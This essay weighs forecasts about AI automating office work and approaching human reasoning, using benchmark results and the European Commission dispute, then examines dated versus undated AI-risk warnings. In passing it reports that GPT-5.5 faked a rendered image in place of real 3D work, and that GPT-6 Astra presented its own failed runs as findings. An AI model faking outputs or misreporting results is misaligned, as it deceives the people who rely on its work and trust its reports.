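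Suleyman made a new forecast on 7 December. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, quotes him as saying that AI will "exceed human-level performance" on "many, if not most" of the tasks in digital knowledge work, probably in 2027 and "certainly by '28". This is much looser than the February version, though Lichtenberg calls it only slightly roomier. "Most, if not all" has become "many, if not most", which would be true if AI did a third of the tasks. Full automation is no longer part of the forecast, and the deadline has moved from August 2027 to some time in 2028. Only the word "exceed" makes the new version more demanding. Suleyman also now expects AI to have "great judgment and taste", which in June he was leaving to people.

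The February forecast can still be graded in August 2027, and whoever does it should use the February wording.

Suleyman bases all these versions of the forecast on extrapolation. He told Decoder that over 15 years, developers had applied a trillion times more computing power to the same general kind of system, and that each tenfold increase had brought steady gains in audio, images, text and code. He expects further increases to let AI match people at many more tasks. The host, a former lawyer, objected that a computer can check whether code runs but has no similar way to check a legal brief. Suleyman replied that nobody can automatically check a conversation either, yet chatbots had reached human level by learning from their users.

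That is a reasonable reply, but it depends on chatbots being at human level. When the host asked how he measured this, Suleyman said his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than what his chief of staff could produce. This is one manager's opinion of one task, and several groups have tested AI on paid work more carefully.

### Contracts, engagement rings and research plans

In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The occupations include lawyers, accountants and project managers. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a person about seven hours. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a client's quote from a price spreadsheet and look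 up the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

Professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's work with an expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the expert in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

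The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety built it from 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, with a median length of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated ad for a tree-care company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

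The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, but both organisations behind the test give 15.8%. Not long before, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* had told managers that the rate was still below 5% and had "barely moved".

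In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of these requirements on average. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in that round met the full standard on any task.

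| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | Tasks from Epoch's own work (11 in October) |
| What AI gets | Instructions and files, with some facts to look up | Instructions and every file it needs | A task for which it must gather context itself |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators | People, using a list of requirements |
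| To pass | Match or beat an expert's work | Match a freelancer's work and satisfy a reasonable client | Meet every requirement |
| Best result | 83% (March 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 82% of requirements, but no task passed (November 2026) |

Agents' Last Exam is another test meant, like GDPval, to represent the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many ordinary tasks don't justify paying for the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, despite doing badly at software engineering. Because GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate, it can't show whether AI can do most office tasks, though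 it may well be the better way to compare the newest models.

### How one technology scores 83%, 16% and zero

Much of the difference comes from what counts as a pass. Epoch's November result is the clearest case, since one model's work scores 82% if you count requirements met and zero if you count finished tasks. The higher score shows that AI is improving, but with no finished tasks, Epoch can't yet hand over the work. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, because models may be meeting the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

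Human level on GDPval is roughly 50%, because if two equally good professionals did every task and the judges never declared a tie, each would win half of the comparisons. A score of 83% is far above that. Human level on the Remote Labor Index is also below 100%, because a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project, particularly as the researchers chose 240 projects out of 550 partly for their quality. A score of 15.8% is surely well below human level, but it's hard to say how far below because the leaderboard doesn't include a second freelancer.

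The tests also cover different work. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in 3D modelling, architecture, animation and audio, and it excludes anything that involves talking to a client. That makes it a poor guide to how well AI can do the work of lawyers and project managers. When the test came out, AI's few successes included report writing and finding data, which are closer to office work than the design projects are. GDPval matches Suleyman's examples much better, so its higher score is more relevant to his claim about performance.

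But GDPval's tasks are tidier than real office work. Somebody has already decided what the task is, collected the files and specified the output. In a real firm, an account manager may first have to find out that the client wants a quote, that last month's price list is out of date and that a colleague promised a discount. Epoch's tasks leave more of this to the model, which is probably one reason it fails at some of them. However, those tasks come from only one organisation and are rather unusual.

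The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything rises slightly, even though longer projects give AI more chances to go wrong. METR's graph relies on the opposite pattern in software, where AI succeeds less often on longer tasks. AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So the kind of work matters more than its length, at least across work this varied, and METR's time horizon can't be used to predict when AI will pass most of these projects.

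Some scores come from AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human judgments of older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, when people gave it 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, when people gave it 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them with each other, but its scores were two to three times too high to compare with scores from people. It probably overrated the models because checking a project requires the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model and looking at it. OpenAI also has an automated judge for GDPval, which agrees with experts somewhat less often than they agree with each other.

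### Nine steps out of ten

Suppose a project has ten steps, AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance that it gets the whole project right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

AI does 90% of the steps correctly but completes only 35% of the projects, so Suleyman's forecast looks more plausible if a "task" means a step than if it means a whole project.

As with the coding agents that surprised Karpathy, small improvements in each step make a big difference to the whole. AI that succeeds at each step 83% of the time completes about 16% of ten-step projects, while at 93% it completes almost half. The 83% and 16% match the GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores only by coincidence. The Remote Labor Index projects don't consist of ten GDPval tasks each, and if they were simple chains of steps, AI would fail more often at the longer ones, which it doesn't.

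The calculation also depends on the steps being independent. If all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of the projects, AI completes the other 90% perfectly, but if every project contains exactly one mistake, it completes none. Epoch's result looks more like the second case, because the best model met most of the requirements but always missed something.

Freelance clients can be just as strict, and are unlikely to pay for a tax return that is only 90% correct. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test by Upwork, the site used to recruit freelancers for the Remote Labor Index. Upwork took 322 real jobs and had experts write between 5 and 20 criteria for each. AI failed a job if it missed even one critical criterion.

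A person can rescue many of these projects by checking each step and fixing the bad ones. AI still does nine tenths of the work, which could save a lot of time, though less than nine tenths of it because checking also takes time. But Suleyman predicted full automation, and these projects would still need a person.

### Most of which tasks?

The easiest version of Suleyman's claim is already true, since the best models usually do a well-defined office task at least as well as an experienced professional when the files are attached. GDPval showed this by the end of 2025, before Suleyman made his forecast, and models have improved a lot since.

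A broader version of the claim would be that AI is as good as most experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. The business professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI in nearly these words. After trying Fable 5.2 in November, he thought it "almost" qualified (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). He added that the definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the 82% from Epoch fairly well. Suleyman could easily be right about performance by August 2027.

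AI completing most freelance projects is further away, but perhaps not by much. In October 2025, the best AI passed one project on the Remote Labor Index for every 39 it failed. Nine months later, it passed one for every 5.3. If that ratio keeps improving at the same rate, AI will pass half of the projects by about March 2027 and nine tenths of them around the beginning of 2028. I wouldn't put much weight on this projection, because it rests on two data points and part of the improvement came from a better set-up. At launch, each model could spend up to $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150, and a second AI criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. An employer could use the same set-up, but $150 isn't much less than the $200 the median freelancer charged.

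Suleyman's 18-month deadline applies to full automation of most office tasks, with nobody checking the results, and this is the version of the claim least likely to come true in time. AI still makes too many mistakes that only a careful person would notice, and it is unreliable at operating ordinary software. In February, the month of Suleyman's interview, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested whether AI could copy an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. It got stuck on the footnotes. Ho gave a 10% chance that AI would manage the whole job by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028 (Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*). Progress since then may have made this too pessimistic. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in roughly 40 minutes each. If AI failed at the same rate on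 routine office computer work, people would have to redo more than a quarter of it, so the work would not be fully automated.

Full automation will probably arrive one task at a time. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* describes research that found AI improving gradually across many workplace tasks. But employers can still stop checking the work suddenly, once it becomes reliably good enough. Epoch has already reached that point with basic charts. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from its test and now partly automates it, though the task is still some way from full automation.

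Employment figures offer only limited evidence about Suleyman's forecast. Angelo reports that American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in 2025, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million cuts the firm counted that year. Employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or fail to mention it when it was the real reason. Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs in 2025 without citing AI as a cause. Angelo also cites a 2025 report in which lawyers and accountants were only testing AI on particular tasks, such as reviewing documents, with small productivity gains.

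These figures are good evidence that AI hadn't automated most office work by the end of 2025, though nobody had claimed that it had. They are too old to show what the models of late 2026 are doing. Newer figures wouldn't settle the matter either, because a firm can automate most of its tasks and keep all of its staff, as Suleyman now says he expects. Profits might be more revealing, since a firm that no longer needed people for most of its office work should have much lower costs or much higher output. Research that Angelo cites found that by the end of 2025 profit margins had risen sharply at the big technology companies and hardly at all elsewhere. The most direct test would be to ask firms in August 2027 what share of their office tasks AI completes without anybody reviewing the result.

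## The European Commission's claim about human reasoning in 2026

In May 2025, the head of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budgets, gave an earlier date than Suleyman's for a vaguer milestone. Ursula von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

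Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money from the start. AI was her first example of something planners can't foresee, and natural disasters were the second. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034. *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* describes it as "more flexible".

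Her argument depends on forecasts having moved a lot, but not on what AI does in 2026. If planners in 2020 had 2050 in mind and the forecast date is now 2032, that change is already a good reason not to fix seven years of spending in advance.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had previously been more careful. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, she said, "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason", and added that some people said five years and others disagreed (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*). In Paris in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Three months later, she said "we" instead of "some".

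The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. Three run companies that profit from AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montréal who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

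Amodei's best-known forecast was about "powerful AI", and its wording had already hardened once inside Anthropic. The table sets it beside the Commission's statements.

| When and where | Milestone | Date | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Amodei's essay | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026, or much later | "could" |
| February 2025, von der Leyen in Paris | Models that approach human reasoning | Within a year | "Some expect" |
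| March 2025, Anthropic's summary | Powerful AI, as in Amodei's essay | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| May 2025, von der Leyen's budget speech | AI that approaches human reasoning | 2026 | "we expect" |

Amodei's essay defined its prediction in fair detail, while "approach human reasoning" has no definition. It is also a much lower standard, so von der Leyen's prediction was easier to fulfil than Amodei's, even though she sounded more certain. She left out the possibility of it taking much longer, and her listeners couldn't tell that the expectation came partly from people who sell AI. Commission staff may have reached the same view independently, but nobody outside the Commission can check their "professional knowledge".

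Another problem is that her comparison between 2050 and 2026 exaggerates how much faster AI is arriving. A date like 2050 is usually a median, whereas 2026 was the earliest date in Amodei's essay. Newspapers made a similar mistake with *AI 2027* and exaggerated a delay.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe and North America. Within a week, more than 200 people had signed it. They came from computer science, cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

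*AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces the opening of the letter. The signatories call von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They ask her to retract the statement, check companies' claims about their products and seek impartial scientific evidence. They add that because the Commission regulates AI companies and buys AI, it needs staff who can tell when a company is exaggerating.

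The letter names the three executives as the basis for her statement but omits Bengio, who isn't a technology boss promoting a product. The omission makes the Commission's sourcing look slightly worse than it was. But Bengio supports the Commission's claim only if he expected this to happen in 2026 and didn't just consider it possible.

Some accounts of the dispute exaggerated von der Leyen's claim. MLex reported in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) that she had claimed AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described her claim as being about superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people, though she hadn't used that word in the passage.

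A Commission spokesperson then said, as quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This is a better argument for a flexible budget than the original one, but von der Leyen had made a prediction when she said "We expect this to happen already next year". The spokesperson neither withdrew it nor explained why the Commission had relied on company executives.

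Four days after the letter came out, the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It had noticed that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, which is made by one of the companies whose chief executives the Commission was citing. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission replied that it has its own AI tool and that people always oversee its use. A chatbot can find a good source, so the link doesn't discredit the answer, but it raises the possibility that officials looked for support after the speech, when they should have had it beforehand.

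The Commission also cited a doubtful source for another claim about AI. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, had claimed that AI boosts patenting in materials science, but Science|Business found that the *Nature* article the Commission cited in support didn't mention AI's effect on patents.

Two of the letter's supporters, Shrishak and Birhane, argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that such claims cost money. They point to the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and to a €7 million project to build the Commission's own AI tool. The data centres are the best example, because how many Europe needs depends on how good AI becomes. Whether the internal tool is worth building doesn't depend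 on what AI can do in 2026. The AI Continent plan commits the Commission to very little, because the prediction is only of a leap "towards" AGI, with no date for reaching it.

### Has AI approached human reasoning?

Less than a month of 2026 remains, but von der Leyen's forecast for the year can't be judged right or wrong because "approach" sets no clear threshold. AI could approach human reasoning for thirty years without reaching it, and an optimist might have said in May 2025 that it was already close.

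The best evidence for von der Leyen's claim comes from mathematics. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis this year, and OpenAI has published computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Many mathematicians now think AI is changing their profession. In June, Leiden University (2026) reported that more than 2,300 people had endorsed a declaration on AI and mathematics. One supporter, the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, said "machine-generated reasoning" was among the things transforming the field. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen had complained that the executives' statements lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", and within about a year AI was producing formal mathematical proofs.

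One might reply that a system isn't close to human reasoning if it can prove a famous theorem but can't count coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test roughly this, with 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had already answered wrongly. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

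The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers were more interested in consistency, so they arranged the questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the groups, and the top five models averaged about 86%.

These failures are weaker evidence against von der Leyen than they first seem. Four people tried one question from each group, without a calculator or any other help, and got 90.8% right. That is seven percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the selection favoured people. Kelly and colleagues had discarded any group whose first question more than one of the four got wrong, and had kept only questions that a model had got wrong.

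Nobody tested whether people are consistent. If a person gets each question right 90.8% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all four in a group right even once is:

0.908⁴ ≈ 0.68

In practice some questions are harder than others, so mistakes would cluster and the true figure would be higher. Still, this gives no reason to think people would do better than the best model under the same rules.

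The model's mistakes differ from people's, though. Allowing GPT-6.2 Astra four tries raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it keeps failing on the same few questions, whereas a person who miscounts the mugs will probably notice on a second look.

Most of the models' mistakes also have little to do with reasoning in the narrow sense. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or getting a direction wrong. The models almost always solved the logical deductions, the questions people found hardest. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. Those are failures of reasoning, but people make them too. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

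Whether the forecast has come true depends on what "human reasoning" covers. If it means working through a hard problem step by step, AI has more than approached it. If it includes understanding what is in a picture, the best models are close but still miss things that people see at once. If it means the judgement needed to do a job from start to finish, AI is further behind. Epoch AI found that none of the models it tested could complete one of its own tasks to the full standard. The first meaning is the most natural, so the forecast looks fairly good.

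### A bad source and a good date

In their letter, the scientists argue separately that the Commission shouldn't base official statements on what AI companies say about AI, and that the statement was inaccurate.

The first was right in November 2025 and is still right. The events of 2026 don't change that, because the Commission didn't know about them when von der Leyen gave the speech. She relied on executives in May 2025, and the evidence available to her then would have been the same if AI had later stalled.

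The second objection has not held up well. The signatories were confident that AI was nowhere near human reasoning, and CADE reports that they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions that it soon would be. But METR had published its time horizon trend eight months earlier, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini had performed at gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. Both were evidence that AI was improving quickly at problems that require reasoning, though neither proves that human-level reasoning was imminent.

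The letter wrongly treated "marketing" as if it meant "false". Discounting what executives say about their own products is sensible, but it only leaves the date uncertain. To show that the date was wrong, the signatories needed evidence about AI rather than about the motives of Amodei, Altman and Huang.

Some of the criticism also relied on a doubtful date. According to saubeidl's summary of the press coverage, the scientists said von der Leyen contradicted a consensus that AI is unlikely to match people before 2050. There was no such consensus, as the two dates from Grace's 2023 survey fall on either side of 2050.

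### What she could have cited

In 2023 von der Leyen told the British summit that an independent scientific community was "essential" for judging AI. By May 2025 she had plenty of work to cite, including METR's trend and the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and backed by national governments and the EU, had come out that January. It found that experts disagreed over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

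The surveys of researchers best supported von der Leyen's argument, because they show how forecasts had changed since the EU planned its budget. By 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI had become about 13 years earlier, a smaller shift than the 24 years her comparison suggested.

The European Commission can now consult a scientific panel on AI, which includes Bengio and is chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge. The EU's AI Act had already provided for the panel in 2024, so it isn't a concession to the letter.

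Von der Leyen could have used the surveys to say, "When we negotiated this budget, AI researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would match people at every task by about 2060. They now put that date at 2047 and see a one-in-ten chance of it happening by 2027, which is about when some of the companies building AI expect it." She would also have needed to say that the same researchers gave a much later date for whole occupations. Her audience could have checked every part of that statement and seen which forecasters have something to sell, and it would have supported a flexible budget as well as her actual claim did.

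## Public warnings with and without dates

Von der Leyen used her date only to argue for a flexible budget. People who want AI companies to slow down or stop have a harder time deciding whether to give one, because naming a year makes a warning more urgent but also easier to discredit. Some leave the year out, while others base their whole argument on it.

### What five warnings ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement doesn't forecast when superintelligence might arrive, though a note above the demand says many AI companies aim to build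 it in the coming decade. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for pursuing the technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent", an objection that doesn't depend on how soon they might succeed.

The institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, and the six months passed. The new demand has no set length and ends only when its two conditions are met.

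The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, avoids naming a year on principle. Its best-known warning is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" would kill everyone. This claim is conditional, so it would not be refuted if a particular year passed without disaster. They also think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing, just as you can be sure that an ice cube in a warm room will melt without knowing how many minutes it will take.

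The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) work for the companies that such warnings are about. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By late July 1,134 people had signed, and the reading list for Wiblin's episode on timelines gives a figure of more than 1,350. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let countries control the speed of automated AI research, arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They have not yet asked anyone to slow this research.

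News reports didn't always keep that distinction. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026), a CNN story, said the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported, more accurately, that they had asked for tools to slow AI if needed.

In the November 2026 update that moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts to 2027, Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent to pause or substantially ‘pace’ frontier AI development". They would prefer an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one build its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI,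 and maybe the model itself.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs about AI. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he quoted a letter he had received the day before from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The institute had found evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, but thought it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. Burnham's own version, reported by Self (2026) in *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*, was more definite about timing than the passage he read out. He said AI could soon reach the point of improving itself without human direction.

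Burnham wants countries to agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he is aiming for a deal among the G20 countries in 2027. He has not given a year for the AI developments he is warning about.

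| Warning | Words about time | What a critic could check |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "not lifted before" two conditions hold | Whether the conditions hold |
| MIRI's book | "If anyone builds it" | Nothing until someone builds it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Companies "could be close to automating AI research" | Very little, since "could" and "close" are both vague |
| AI Futures Project | "If SAR is coming in 2027" | Whether a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists by the end of 2027 |
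| Burnham | "dangerous tipping point" | Whether the G20 reaches a deal in 2027 |

*Pacing the Frontier* gives no year, although the staff who signed it are better placed than almost anyone to suggest one, and several have done so elsewhere. More than a thousand people signed the statement, so it could contain only what all of them accepted, and they probably have very different dates in mind. Signatories who added personal comments were often bolder. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote of being surprised by the speed of progress every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions", which suggests that any year in the statement might have been out of date within months.

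### What a missed date costs

The case for naming a year is that a minister with many urgent problems will put an undated one last. A year also lets people plan and find out later who was right.

The argument against putting dates in public warnings is that people remember failed predictions. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer" stories about AI had been wrong. He argued that they depended on a rapid take-off, in which one company's AI would improve itself and leave everyone else behind, and that nothing like that was happening.

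Sacks was too early in treating people's disappointment with GPT-5 as a failed prediction, because no prominent deadline had passed. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a take-off, had come out only four months earlier, and in its scenario AI does not transform AI research until 2027. Fifteen months after Sacks's claim, METR's evidence from Anthropic indicated that the speed-up from AI was ahead of that scenario.

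But his argument will become much stronger if there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues write that one will "likely" exist by then, which leaves a substantial chance that it won't. Their opponents will quote the year without dwelling on the word "likely".

Even forecasters who judge probabilities perfectly will seem to raise false alarms. Suppose someone issues ten unrelated warnings and correctly gives each a 10% chance of coming true. On average, nine of the ten will look like false alarms, and there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten will. If one of the warnings does come true, a public that stops listening after the third false alarm will probably miss it.

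People who say that AI is a long way off don't seem to lose as much credibility when they are wrong. In early 2026 Wiblin tried to explain why experts' timelines had been getting longer. He now describes the result as perhaps "the worst-timed thing I’ve ever published", because the evidence began to point the other way just as the research was finished. People rarely publicize this kind of error. When a forecast that AI won't do something for ten years turns out to be wrong, it attracts little attention, and often nobody has written it down. Wiblin also observes that since 2021 the mood about AI has swung up and down somewhat independently of the technology. If so, people who name early dates will lose credibility in some years and regain it in others, whether or not their deadlines have passed.

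Leaving out the year doesn't completely avoid the problem. Readers of an urgent warning will assume the danger is near, and may feel misled if nothing has happened in five years. MIRI may lose readers this way even though its claim would not have been disproved.

### When is a 10% chance enough?

The usual reply to Sacks is that preparing for an early date doesn't require confidence in it, just as most people who insure their house don't expect it to burn down. Whether this reply is right depends on the numbers used, and the arithmetic is easy to check.

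Let p be the chance that AI reaches some disruptive level within two years, L the loss if a country is unprepared, s the share of that loss that preparing would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. Preparing is worth it, on average, if:

p × s × L > C

Here are some invented figures for a preparation that costs $20 billion:

| Chance within two years | Loss if unprepared | Share prevented | Expected saving | Worth $20 billion? |
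|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 billion | All | $50 billion | Yes |
| 10% | $500 billion | 40% | $20 billion | Break-even |
| 10% | $500 billion | 25% | $12.5 billion | No |
| 10% | $150 billion | All | $15 billion | No |
| 3% | $500 billion | All | $15 billion | No |

At a 10% chance, the loss has to be more than ten times the cost if the preparation works perfectly, and more than forty times the cost if it prevents only a quarter of the damage. The third row is probably the most important for AI, because people who agree about the danger often have no idea how well any particular measure would work. According to The Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Such limitations make the loss more likely, but also lower s for any plan that depends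 on those methods.

The formula also assumes that a government must decide now. If it could count on six months' clear warning and needed only three to prepare, it should keep its $20 billion and wait. Waiting might work for retraining schemes but is unlikely to work for an international agreement, which takes years to negotiate. This is a good argument for starting first on the measures that take longest.

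Sacks's objection fits into the same sum. Suppose that preparing for something that doesn't arrive makes people less willing to listen next time, and that this does damage worth R. The condition becomes:

p × s × L > C + (1 − p) × R

With the figures in the first row, preparing is worthwhile as long as R is below about $33 billion. A loss of credibility can therefore change the decision, but only if R is large compared with everything else in the calculation. R depends heavily on the wording of the warning. If nothing happens, a government that announced "2027" has been refuted, but one that announced a 10% chance has not, so its R is smaller. Giving the probability is also more honest, although it makes a worse headline.

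Many of the people who issue these warnings are worried about extinction, not a loss of $500 billion. If the loss is $500 trillion, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough to justify spending $20 billion. But the same reasoning would justify spending that much to guard against any imaginable catastrophe that can't quite be ruled out. A case for acting on AI in particular requires evidence that the chance isn't tiny. That includes evidence about timing, so the dispute over dates still matters when the possible loss is huge.

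### Cheap requests and expensive ones

The five warnings differ greatly in how much they ask for, and this affects how much each one needs a date. Research into tools for slowing AI down costs little compared with the industry it would govern. Even a small chance that AI research will soon be automated is enough to justify it, so the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* barely weaken their case by writing "could be close" instead of giving a date.

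A pause would cost much more, and nobody knows how much. If it cost $200 billion and would entirely prevent a $500 billion loss, a 10% chance of the loss wouldn't justify it, but a 50% chance would. Lifland and colleagues don't rely on a small chance. They need the early date to justify a request this expensive, so if their forecast is wrong, they lose much of their case for pausing immediately.

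A pause could also fail to prevent anything. If one careful company stops and three careless ones carry on, s may be close to zero or even negative, since the careless companies would then lead. This is presumably why the authors want the whole industry to stop together. AI company staff express the same worry about slowing down alone.

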